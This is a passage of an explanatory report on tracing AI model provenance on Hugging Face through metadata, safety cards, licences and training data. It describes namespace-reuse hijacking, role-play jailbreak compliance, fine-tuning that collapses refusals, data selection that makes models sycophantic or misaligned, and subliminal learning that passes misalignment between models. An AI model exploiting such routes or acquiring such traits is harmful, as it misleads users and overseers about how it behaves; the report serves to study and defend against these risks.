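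The `base_model` field contains only a name or a list of names, so it doesn't show which version of the weights a model was trained on. Suppose Deskhand trains Heron-Support on Northfield's Heron-Chat, and Northfield then discovers a safety flaw in Heron-Chat and uploads corrected weights to the same repository. Heron-Support may still have the flaw, but its card names `northfield/Heron-Chat`, and anyone who follows the link reads about the corrected model.

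Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* explains that users can download earlier versions from the commit history, so the old weights may still be available. An investigator could compare Heron-Support's upload date with Heron-Chat's history and guess which version Deskhand used. The guess would be wrong if Deskhand had downloaded the weights months before publishing its own model.

### Names that change hands

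A model's name can come to refer to somebody else's model. Owners can rename a repository or move it to another account, and the Hub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this redirect can fail after somebody deletes the old account. Anyone may then register the account's name and create a model with the old model's name, and the Hub sends visitors to that model instead of redirecting them.

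Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names and showed that cloud services run by Google and Microsoft would deploy their replacement models. Google now scans every day for models whose owners have disappeared. The researchers also found thousands of open-source software projects, and some model cards, that referred to names a stranger could claim. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

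They were mainly concerned with software that downloads models by name, but `base_model` uses the same names. If Northfield closed its account and a stranger took it over, Heron-Support's card could link to the stranger's model as its parent. That would make the record wrong without changing Heron-Support's own weights. It could be worse for an adapter, because a user's software may fetch the parent by name and load whatever it finds.

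Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers pin a model to a particular commit when they download it. Adding the commit's identifier to the links between models would also improve the family record. Deskhand's link would then show which version of Heron-Chat it started from. The Hub's version-control software computes the identifier from the repository's contents and history, so the link would also expose a new owner who had copied only Heron-Chat's name.

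In *Model Card* (2024), a programmer called mofosyne asked for `base_model` to hold details such as the parent model's version, author and web address. Hugging Face's staff declined because the change would break many of their own services and other people's programs, which rely on the field containing plain names. They did accept a separate, optional property, `base_model_sources`, for use alongside `base_model`.

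By then mofosyne had added matching entries to GGUF, a file format used to share many quantised models. The example versions given for these entries are labels like "1.0", which are less exact than a commit identifier and help only if the parent's maker numbers releases consistently. But the entries are stored in the model file itself. Smallbits could use them to record which version of Heron-Duet it had quantised, and the record would remain even if mixbench deleted the original.

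## How often the record mentions safety testing

A reader who traces Heron-Duet-GGUF back to Heron-Chat will find the right cards, but they may not mention any safety tests. Two surveys from 2026 seem to conflict on how often cards cover safety. Chae and colleagues report safety content for 75.2% of the models they examined, while Erfan and colleagues found a safety-risk assessment for only 9.76%.

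The surveys covered different models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026, and Erfan and colleagues examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The top 500 would make up about 0.5% of the larger group. Even if three-quarters of them had a safety assessment, they would add less than half a percentage point to the larger survey's result, so both figures could be right. The two teams also counted very different things, which probably matters more.

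### Keywords and form fields

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words from twelve lists based on a guide to AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. One match was apparently enough for a card to count as mentioning a risk. Some of the words are specific, such as "malware" and "phishing", but others are ordinary, such as "availability", "synthetic" and "ecosystem". The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word that starts with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities matches it. That probably explains why more than half of the models (256) matched this list.

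The keyword counts show that documentation follows company habits. Cards from Meta and Google tend to contain many of the words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tend to contain few. A model's popularity within the top 500 made almost no difference to the count.

Erfan and colleagues used a program from OWASP, a software security organisation, to produce an AI bill of materials for each model. This is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system, with fields such as licence, limitations and intended use. The program reads a model's repository and fills in the fields it can. It filled in technical limitations for 16.74% of the models.

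Eleven fields were empty in all 97,940 files. Seven of these were model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and metrics. The most likely explanation is that the program failed to extract the information. Hugging Face asks uploaders to describe intended uses, and if only one in a thousand had done so, about 98 files should have had an entry. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may affect which fields appear, and OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists automated extraction among the things the project was still improving.

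The same problem may explain why the survey found so few meaningful descriptions. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful one, and the rest contained placeholder text. Most card authors write their description as ordinary prose, which the program may not have recognised.

The 9.76% figure could therefore be too low if the program also missed safety assessments written as prose, or too high if it accepted text from blank templates. Among 2,216 models that had a declared dataset and a linked paper but no licence, the program found technical limitations for 1,853 (84%) and a safety-risk assessment for only 7%. The limitations text probably came from one template repeated many times.

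### Removing the blank templates

Some training libraries create a card with a heading for risks and the words "More information needed" underneath. Two earlier surveys tried to exclude such cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) examined all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. It found a section on risks or limitations in 64,116, but 52,983 of those contained only the default template. Only 9,668 cards described an actual risk. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza et al., 2025) studied 456,545 working models from June 2024 and removed placeholder text before counting.

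| Survey | Models or cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Apparently, at least one safety keyword | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, mid-2026 | A safety-risk field that the program filled in | 9.76% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, July 2024 | Any section on risks or limitations | 14% |
| Rao and colleagues | The same cards | A description of at least one risk | 2.1% |
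| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 working models, June 2024 | Risk text other than placeholders | 2.2% |

The last two figures are reassuringly close, given that the teams used different methods. They are two years old and cover the whole Hub, so the rate may well be higher for popular models today. Still, the difference between 14% and 2.1% on the same set of cards shows how much the result depends on what a survey counts.

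Describing a risk is also much easier than testing for it. Many of the statements that Rao and colleagues collected would fit almost any model, such as "makes mistakes" or "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". None of these surveys counted cards that report safety test results, so nobody knows how common such cards are. On the Hub as a whole, they are probably rarer than cards that describe a risk.

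Developers who test their models seem more willing to discuss risks. Among 7,092 models with known size and training data, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the odds of a card documenting risks were about two and a half times as high if it also reported an evaluation. But among 789 models on a public leaderboard, higher scores were associated with less discussion of risks. This second result is weaker evidence because it rests on only about 70 cards with any risk text. In interviews for *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool that drafts risk sections, developers said they usually concentrate on the technical parts of a card and often overlook risks.

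### How a nearly empty file scores 54 out of 100

OWASP's program also gives each bill of materials a completeness score. For each of five categories, it multiplies the share of fields filled in by the category's weight. It adds up the results and then takes off 5% to 25% if too many important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31, which sounds as if the typical model is about half documented. Multiplying each category's average by its weight shows where the points come from:

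| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.0 |

The required fields are the file format's name, the format's version, a serial number and the file's version. All four describe the bill of materials rather than the model, so every valid file gets 20 points before the program has collected any information about the model. A file can get most of the remaining points by listing the model's name, its supplier and a link to its web page.

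Any safety information would fall under model-card documentation, which also includes technical details such as tokenizer type (a tokenizer splits text into pieces for the model). The lowest score in the survey was 46.6, exactly what a file would get with the lowest recorded value in every category and a 5% penalty. Only 1.8 of that file's points before the penalty come from model-card documentation, so with the same penalty and nothing from the model card, it would still score about 45.

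A valid file is one that other software can read. This helps a company list the models it uses, but it doesn't mean that anybody has tested those models. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to assume that a bill of materials is complete just because it exists.

### What a usable safety entry contains

Here are two entries that Deskhand might put on Heron-Support's card. The first is a generic disclaimer:

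> Heron-Support may produce offensive or inaccurate answers. Please use it responsibly.

The second reports a test:

> Heron-Support (commit 7c1e40b) was tested on 3 October 2026 with the 400 requests in HarmBench. The model complied with 22 requests sent directly and 148 presented as role-play. It ran at temperature 0 with no system prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. HarmBench's own classifier judged the answers.

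The keyword search would count the first entry and class it under information security, because "offensive" is on the keyword list for that category. But a reader would learn almost nothing about Heron-Support from it. A company could learn from the second entry that the model usually refuses a blunt request but complies more than a third of the time when the request is disguised in a simple way. The company could also repeat the test on its own copy. The commit identifier shows which weights Deskhand tested.

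A safety score also depends on how the test was run. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, its published results come from sending each request directly, whereas the original test wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier to judge the answers. A model card that gives only "HarmBench: 95% safe" could refer to either version.

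The safety card template that Chae and colleagues propose covers most of this. It has separate lines for role-play, gradual escalation, direct requests, paraphrases and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It also has fields for the number of test prompts, who or what judged the answers, and how much effort it took to remove the safeguards. The full template is several pages long, which may be too much for a hobbyist, but even the four sentences above would be a large improvement on most cards.

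Published results seldom include all the settings needed to repeat a test, even outside the Hub. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from leaderboards, developers' reports and other public sources. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

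Readers could also rarely check a score against a second source, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues found that results from the developer alone made up just 0.8% of the total for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents. Someone looking for a safety score may therefore be more likely to find it on a third-party leaderboard than on the developer's model card.

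### Safety benchmarks on the Hub

Anyone can propose an evaluation result for a model on the Hub, so a model's own page could show scores from outsiders. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face launched this system, Community Evals, in early 2026. A benchmark's owner registers it with a file that specifies how to run the test, and the benchmark's page then collects scores from model repositories across the Hub.

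So far the system seems to contain little about safety. In early 2026, OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* covered 11 official benchmarks under the headings of math, knowledge, coding, vision, agent and language, but had no safety heading. Hugging Face may have added a safety benchmark since, but the examples in its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* are also tests of ability, such as solving programming problems.

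The leaderboard format would suit safety results fairly well. Each entry includes the model, its score, who submitted the score and whether anyone has verified it. Entries have no field for attack conditions, only optional notes, but the owner of a safety benchmark could fix the conditions in the registration file, for example by registering direct requests and role-play as two tests. Readers could then compare Heron-Support with Heron-Chat under the same attack.

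### When a derived model copies its parent's card

Rao and colleagues report that 96% of the risk sections they found were exact duplicates. Most of the duplicates were blank templates, so the figure is weaker evidence of copying between models than it seems. But the 9,668 cards that described an actual risk contained at most 2,672 different texts, so roughly 7,000 of them repeated another card's wording.

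The researchers suspect that people who fine-tune a well-known model often reuse its risk section. They didn't check which models were related, and some of the repetition may come from developers using the same text for several sizes of one model. But copying from the original model's card would also help explain why risk sections became rarer as the Hub grew, falling from 17% of cards in October 2022 to 14% in July 2024.

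Copying a general warning does little harm, because if Heron-Chat sometimes invents facts, Heron-Support probably does too. Copying a test result is more dangerous. Suppose Northfield's card for Heron-Chat states that "the model refused 97% of harmful requests", and Deskhand pastes the sentence into its card for Heron-Support. The sentence was true of Heron-Chat, but in Deskhand's card "the model" means Heron-Support, which nobody has tested. If Northfield had named Heron-Chat and its commit in the sentence, a reader of Deskhand's card could at least see that the result belonged to another model.

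A model with a card copied from its parent can also look well documented in a survey, because the card contains all the parent's keywords. Erfan and colleagues found that quantised copies of famous models such as Llama and Gemma were common among the 269 files with the highest completeness score. The people who made these copies may have kept the original developer's card.

Chae and colleagues' template lets the maker of a derived model refer to the parent's safety card but not copy it word for word. The maker should also state which parts still apply and repeat the safety tests after any significant change. For a quantised copy like Heron-Duet-GGUF, a link to the parent's results and a few spot checks might be enough. Rao and colleagues classed cards that only linked to another card as lacking real risk information, although by the template's standard such a link is better than a pasted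 copy.

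## What a licence reveals

A parent model's card includes a licence, which the maker of a derived model may be legally required to pass on. The licence sets out what others may do with the model and what they must do if they redistribute it. It can be useful evidence of where a model came from, but much weaker evidence of how the model behaves. Readers often infer more from a licence than its terms, for example that an Apache label means nobody upstream has a claim on the model, or that a long list of forbidden uses means the developer was cautious.

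### Permissive licences, restricted licences and use policies

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, modify and sell a work for any purpose. Their main condition is that redistributors keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Programmers wrote them for software, and they are now the most common licences for models too. Chae and colleagues found a permissive licence on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models, and 223 of the 500 used Apache 2.0.

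Other licences restrict what people may do with a model. Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable use policy. *The ML Supply Chain in the Era of Software 2.0* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences also limit use in products with more than 700 million monthly users. That limit seems meant to protect Meta's business, so a restrictive licence isn't always a sign of concern about harm. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow people to modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses, and anyone who redistributes the model generally has to pass the restrictions on. Google's terms for its Gemma models forbid uses such as sexual chatbots and require redistributors to give every recipient a copy of the terms.

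Some developers publish a use policy separately from the licence. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a usage policy on its website, but the model cards don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues therefore didn't count it. They found a use policy on the cards of 106 models (21.2%). Qwen models make up another 19.2% of the sample, so including Alibaba's policy would nearly double the figure.

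A permissive licence isn't a sign of carelessness either. OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, which it had tested under tampering.

### How often uploaders declare a licence

In their sample of 378 popular text-generation models, Chen and colleagues found no licence for 28.3%. The survey by Erfan and colleagues gives a similar figure, since 71,640 of its 97,940 files listed a licence and about 27% did not. The field is empty more often on the Hub as a whole:

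| Models | Source | No declared licence |
|---|---|---|
| 760,460 public models, July 2024 | Stalnaker and colleagues | 62.2% |
| 317,133 language models | Ajibode and colleagues | 59.6% |
| 378 popular text-generation models | Chen and colleagues | 28.3% |
| 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Erfan and colleagues | 26.9% |
| 500 most-downloaded models | Chae and colleagues | 15.0% |

If copyright covers a model's weights at all, copying them usually requires permission, and a blank licence field gives none. Asking the uploader may not help much. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 171 licence discussions on Hugging Face model pages. About a fifth were questions about what the terms allowed, and half of all 171 were still open when the researchers collected them.

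### A licence as evidence of ancestry

A model with the tag `llama3` very probably has some connection to Meta's Llama 3, because the developer of an unrelated model would have little reason to accept Meta's terms. The tag is most useful when the uploader has left `base_model` blank, although it points only to a family of models and not to a particular parent.

A licence can also point to a relationship that the `base_model` field can't record. Stalnaker and colleagues report that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences let people use Llama to train another model only if they release that model under the same licence, as a Llama derivative. A `llama3` tag might therefore indicate that a model was distilled from Llama, although a reader couldn't tell from the tag alone whether the developer started from Llama's weights or only trained on its answers.

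DeepSeek's distilled models are a clearer case. Chae and colleagues explain that they are covered by both the MIT licence and the terms of their original base models. A reader can tell from the additional terms that DeepSeek started from somebody else's weights.

A licence can also affect a model's name. The Llama 3 licence requires the names of derived models to begin with the name of the family. Stalnaker and colleagues found 3,335 models with the `llama3` tag in July 2024, but only 473 (14.2%) had names that began with "llama3". They apparently searched for that exact string, which would miss a name beginning "Llama-3", so the true share of compliant names may be higher.

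The exact spelling hardly matters to someone tracing a model's origin. In the same group, 72.6% of the names contained "llama" and another 11.5% contained only "l3", so about 84% contained some hint of the family. But every model in the group had the right licence tag. Uploaders who replace the licence may also be less careful about the name, and a search for the tag won't find their models.

### How licences change from parent to child

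Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between a parent model and a model derived from it, and found that the two licences differed in 15% of them. The 20 most common licences can be ordered, with the Gemma licence first and most of the Llama licences close behind, so that 84% of the changes go from an earlier licence to a later one. Models derived from Gemma switched most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's restrictions on use.

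Laufer and colleagues suggest that the preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Stalnaker and colleagues, writing about the Llama 3 naming rule, think it more likely that uploaders don't know the terms. Ignorance seems at least as plausible an explanation for the licence changes, especially since a training script may have filled in the licence line.

Stalnaker and colleagues found that the parent and child models had different licences in 24% of 274,104 links, but they counted a missing licence as a difference. In 29.2% of the differing pairs, only the parent had a licence, and in another 15.9%, only the child did. Without those pairs, about 13% of all the links join models with different licences, close to the result from Laufer and colleagues.

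Some of these changes break no rule. On 7,427 links, the licence changed from Apache 2.0 to CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use, and Apache 2.0 generally lets people add such restrictions to their own versions. The licence changed the other way on 11,001 links. Merging also makes some differences unavoidable. If Heron-Support and Plover-Stories have different licences, Heron-Duet can't have the same single licence as both.

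Other changes may affect only the label. On 1,720 links, the parent's licence was `other` and the child's was `llama3`. An uploader could enter Meta's Llama 3 licence either way, so some of those pairs may have identical terms.

### Counting conflicts

A change of licence creates a conflict when the child's licence permits something that the parent's forbids, or omits something that the parent's requires. Wang and colleagues looked for conflicts in chains that link software on GitHub to the models it uses and the datasets behind those models. They listed each licence's terms, such as commercial use, and recorded whether the licence permits, forbids or requires each one. They counted a conflict when a licence permitted something that a licence earlier in the chain, closer to the dataset, forbade. By this test, 35,726 of 68,778 chains (52%) had at least one conflict.

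These licence conflicts are weak evidence that people are dropping safety restrictions. More than half of the conflicts between software and models involved a missing licence on one side. Another 23% were between MIT and Apache 2.0, which developers routinely combine. Among conflicts between models and their parents, 4.08% were Apache 2.0 models built on Llama 2 models. The published percentages for this group fit a total of only 49 conflicts, so the 4.08% would be two conflicts.

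Ajibode and colleagues instead counted the distinct sequences of licences found along chains of language models, such as CC BY-NC 4.0 followed by Apache 2.0. They found a conflict in 87 of 250 sequences (34.8%). After a program predicted the missing licences, with about 74% accuracy in tests, they found a conflict in 154 of 419 sequences (36.8%). Some of the additional conflicts may come from wrong predictions.

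Both percentages are shares of distinct sequences, not of models or chains, so each sequence counts once however many chains it occurs in. The 15 most common sequences cover about 95% of the chains with declared licences. Only one of the 15 is a conflict under the researchers' rules, and it occurs in 0.31% of chains. Even if all the less common sequences were conflicts, conflicts would affect at most about 5.5% of the chains with declared licences.

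This limit covers only the conflicts the researchers could detect. They followed one parent of each merge and excluded sequences containing `other` because that label doesn't identify the terms. Heron-Chat has the licence `other`, so their check would have skipped the whole Heron family.

### Apache 2.0 on a model with a restricted parent

Suppose Northfield's terms forbid using Heron-Chat or any model derived from it for medical advice. The terms also require redistributors to pass them on and to begin each derived model's name with "Heron". Deskhand followed the naming rule but listed Heron-Support's licence as Apache 2.0. Mixbench and smallbits then used Apache 2.0 as well.

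A clinic that relies on Heron-Duet-GGUF's licence to use the model for advising patients could be breaking Northfield's terms without having seen them, because Deskhand had no power to grant permissions that Northfield had withheld. The larger danger may be to the patients. If Northfield added the ban because Heron-Chat gave unsafe doses in testing, the new label leaves out a safety warning as well as a legal restriction.

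The clinic might also take the Apache label to mean that the model has no restricted ancestor. The `base_model` links and the word "Heron" would show that it has one. If Deskhand had called its model SupportBot and left `base_model` blank, Northfield's licence would have been the only clue on the page to the model's origin, and replacing that licence would have removed the clue.

Comparing the clinic's model with its immediate parent wouldn't reveal the problem, because Heron-Duet and Heron-Duet-GGUF have the same licence. The mismatch appears only between Heron-Chat and Heron-Support, two links further back. A missing parent anywhere along that path would hide it.

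The licence mismatch may mean that Deskhand overlooked Northfield's terms, accepted a script's default or assumed that fine-tuning had made the model its own. Deskhand may also have negotiated separate permission, which the card wouldn't necessarily mention. The mismatch is a good reason to ask Deskhand about the terms and to check the rest of its card. It isn't evidence that Deskhand weakened Heron-Chat's refusals, since a model with the wrong licence can still refuse everything its parent refused.

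For an adapter, the same mismatch is harder to interpret because the uploader may have meant Apache 2.0 to cover only the adapter's own weights. Users also need the parent model, so the parent's terms would apply to them anyway.

### Whether use restrictions protect anyone

Use restrictions can prevent some harm even if nobody goes to court. A hospital with a legal department will probably obey a clear ban on medical use, and the ban may be its first sign that the model is unsuitable. A written rule also gives a hosting platform grounds for removing a model. Chae and colleagues add that explicit rules help honest researchers, who would otherwise have to guess what a developer allows.

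The rules are difficult to enforce against anyone else. Chae and colleagues explain that an open-source licence grants permission without requiring anyone to accept it, while a use policy generally binds only people who have agreed to it in some way. US courts have been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link, without clear notice. Alibaba would struggle to rely on a policy that its Qwen cards don't mention. Apache 2.0 also leaves little room for an additional ban, because it already grants broad rights to use the work and lists every condition for redistributing it.

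A restricted licence such as Northfield's avoids the conflict with Apache 2.0, but copyright may not protect the weights it covers. Copyright normally requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues think model weights are unlikely to qualify, although there is no settled precedent. Northfield might still have a contract with Deskhand if Deskhand clicked to accept the terms. Northfield would have a much weaker claim against the clinic, which saw only Apache 2.0.

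Asking developers to comply with licences gets mixed results. Wang and colleagues reported 60 licence conflicts to the developers responsible, choosing active and popular projects that could solve the problem by changing or clarifying a licence. Developers confirmed 11 of the conflicts and had fixed eight by the time the researchers wrote. They rejected nine reports and hadn't answered the other 40. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved licences written for AI models, such as Llama 2 and RAIL.

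Correcting the record doesn't change how a model behaves. If Northfield replaced its terms with the MIT licence, Heron-Chat's weights would stay the same, so it would refuse the same requests. A criminal who wants help with phishing emails is unlikely to stop because of a clause in a licence. The restrictions mainly affect people already willing to follow rules, and they help those people only if those people see the terms.

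Chae and colleagues propose a new licence, adapted from Apache 2.0, that would include a use policy and replace the copyright notice with the model card. If redistributors had to keep the card as they now have to keep the notice, Deskhand would have had to pass on Northfield's two paragraphs about safety training. Some uploaders would ignore this requirement, as they ignore existing ones, and those who complied would still need to label the text as a description of the parent model.

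## What declared training data reveals

Training on new data changes a model's weights, which a new licence doesn't, so a truthful list of datasets should be better evidence of how the model behaves. On the Hub, this list contains only names. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* gives the example of camembert-base, a French language model with this entry:

```
datasets:
- oscar
```

An entry naming Oscar, a collection of web text, doesn't show how much of it the developers used, what they filtered out or mixed in, or in what order they trained the model on it. It doesn't give the version either. On Hugging Face's forum, a user named Olivier asked how to find out which version of a dataset had gone into a model. Staff suggested recording it in an optional line of the evaluation results, which is an odd place because the example there describes test data. They added that Hugging Face's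 training software didn't copy the version automatically.

A dataset can also contain other datasets. The Pile, an example given by Rahman and colleagues, includes text from arXiv and PubMed Central. Each dataset has its own page, where Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* recommends including a card that describes the contents and any potential biases. But only 15% of the roughly 450,000 datasets on the Hub had a card in June 2025, and about 233 datasets disappeared each day that summer. If a dataset is private or gone, a reader may be able to learn only its name.

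### How often uploaders name their data

Chen and colleagues audited 378 popular text-generation models and judged that all but seven needed a dataset entry. They found none for 285 of those 371 models (76.8%). That share may exaggerate the problem, because quantised copies and merges usually involve no new training data, and the audit probably included far more than seven of them. The researchers counted only 41 of the 177 models with a declared parent as fine-tunes, so most of the other 136 were probably quantised copies or merges. Without those 136, the share with no entry would still be roughly 64% or more.

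The fine-tunes are a fairer test because each must have had some training data, and only 11 of the 41 named any. The sample is small, but even a generous estimate from it would leave most fine-tunes without an entry. Chen and colleagues checked whether the declared parent models were correct, but they checked only whether the dataset field was filled in.

Erfan and colleagues found dataset information in 38,542 of their 97,940 files (39.35%). The rate was about 84% for image classifiers, 38% for text generators and 20% for text-to-image models. It was 65% for models with a linked paper and 35% for the rest.

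Even a complete entry usually covers only the latest step. Neither Heron-Duet-GGUF nor Heron-Duet lists any datasets, since quantising and merging required none. Two links back, Heron-Support's card names `deskhand/support-chats`. Northfield named no datasets for Heron-Chat, so the text that taught the model language and the examples that taught it to refuse are both missing. If the audit's rates held independently, a reader of a quantised fine-tune could find the fine-tune's dataset only about 18% of the time (0.685 × 11/41).

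Some uploaders copy the parent model's dataset list instead. Rahman and colleagues found that a fine-tune called Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a quantised copy with a matching name each listed 87 datasets. The copy's list is probably helpful, but the field doesn't show which datasets were inherited and which the uploader added.

### What a truthful entry can show

The clearest warning is a declared dataset made to remove refusals. If Heron-Support's card listed a collection of harmful requests with helpful answers, a reader would have good reason to test the model before using it. Users can also filter the Hub's models by dataset, so someone who discovers that a dataset is poisoned can find the models that declare it. That search would miss most of the affected models if other fine-tunes resemble those in the audit.

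A dataset's name alone may not show whether training on it made a model more or less safe. A developer could use BeaverTails, a public dataset built around harmful questions, to train a model to refuse those questions or to answer them, and could accurately list the dataset in either case.

A dataset's licence can also limit how people may use the data, so a company has another set of terms to check. However, *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which more than 70% of datasets on popular hosting sites lacked licence information.

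A dataset entry can cast doubt on a test score too. In the earlier example, Heron-Support complied with only 22 of HarmBench's 400 direct requests. If Deskhand had trained it to refuse those requests, the result would be weak evidence of how it handles others. A dataset entry listing HarmBench would reveal the overlap. A blank field wouldn't rule out overlap, and neither would an entry naming a large web collection, which may contain copies of the test.

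### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the damage depends on how closely the new data resembles the model's safety training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves. They started with Meta's Llama 2 base models, which had no safety training, and taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They taught refusal using answers from Meta's chat model to about 7,700 questions from the BeaverTails dataset.

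They then trained the models further on four datasets. The first was Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, and the second was SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The third had 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. For the fourth, they grouped Alpaca's items by how the model represented them internally and drew 100 from a group of requests for lists. Finally, they sent each model harmful requests and used a separate classifier to judge the answers.

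| Further training data | Harmful answers, 7B model | Harmful answers, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| 100 list requests from Alpaca | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| 100 harmful requests and answers | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| 52,000 Alpaca items | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| SAMSum, 16,000 conversations | 29.7% | 53.3% |

The 100 list requests did about as much damage as 100 examples of harmful behaviour, and far more than the 52,000 Alpaca items. The truthful metadata entry for both the list requests and the 52,000 items is "Alpaca", so even a reader who knows the dataset well can't predict its effect from the name alone.

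To test the effect of similarity, Hsiung and colleagues repeated the safety training on subsets of the safety data. Each subset had 1,000 or 5,000 examples, which were the most similar to the later training data, the least similar, or randomly selected. The researchers compared examples using the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations. Safety training on the most similar examples usually held up worst. For the 13B model trained on SAMSum, the harmful share was 80.3% with the 5,000 most similar safety examples and 70.0% with the 5,000 least similar, a gap the researchers highlight as 10.33 percentage points.

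The evidence that similarity matters is weaker than the evidence that harmless data can do damage. Most of the gaps for the 7B model were under six points, and one was in the opposite direction. The percentages fit a test of about 300 requests, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The 13B models with the most similar safety data were already worse before the further training, at 16.7% against 10.3% on average across the four datasets, which could account for much of the 10.33-point gap.

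If the similarity effect is real, predicting the damage would require comparing Deskhand's conversations with Northfield's safety data, which nobody could do from a public card. Hsiung and colleagues argue that developers should keep their safety data confidential, because an attacker could use it to choose the most damaging training examples. They suggest that companies offering fine-tuning compare the datasets privately and choose a parent model whose safety data is unlike the customer's training data.

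A short list of dataset names can also leave out safety examples that were mixed into the training data. In the study, adding safety examples equal to 3% of the SAMSum data reduced the 7B model's harmful share after training from 29.7% to 2.7%. With Alpaca, the same proportion helped less, reducing the share from 32.3% to 21.7%. A reader of Heron-Support's card can't tell whether Deskhand added safety examples.

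### Data that another model wrote or chose

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the answers in Alpaca. Anyone who trains on them is distilling that model to some degree, but a dataset entry that names only Alpaca doesn't show this. Chae and colleagues worry about hidden heritage, and this is one form of it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now also filter training text, label which answers are better and judge outputs. A dataset entry has no place to record any of these roles.

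A model can influence a dataset even if people wrote every word of it. A method called logit-linear selection starts with preference data, in which each request comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A teacher model scores each pair twice, once with an instruction such as "flatter the user" and once without it:

*w* = (preference for the preferred answer with the instruction) − (the same preference without it)

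Here a preference is the difference between the teacher's log-probabilities for the two answers. If the difference is 3 with the instruction and 1 without it, *w* is 2. The method trains a student on the pairs with the highest scores, and no single pair needs to look suspicious.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small teacher model to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. Training on the selected pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the teacher's instruction. A random selection from the same dataset had less effect. An uploader who trained a model on either selection could truthfully list "Tulu 2.5" as its training data.

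Removing suspicious answers from training data doesn't reliably prevent a model from picking up another model's misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter answers from deliberately misaligned models, and training on the remaining answers still passed on some of the misalignment. The transfer was strongest between models of the same family but still substantial across families.

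### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, trained a student model on the rest and asked the student to name its favourite animal. It often named the animal from the teacher's instruction. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, to measure how much of the change came from training on numbers alone. They found the effect as well when the trait was misalignment, and when the data was code or written reasoning.

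The effect mostly depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. A simplified version starts with a student whose weights are θ and a teacher whose weights are θ + *d*, where *d* is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how the outputs respond to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and *d* is

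*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A small step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input, and will usually move it closer. This guarantee doesn't apply if the two models start from unrelated weights, and it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

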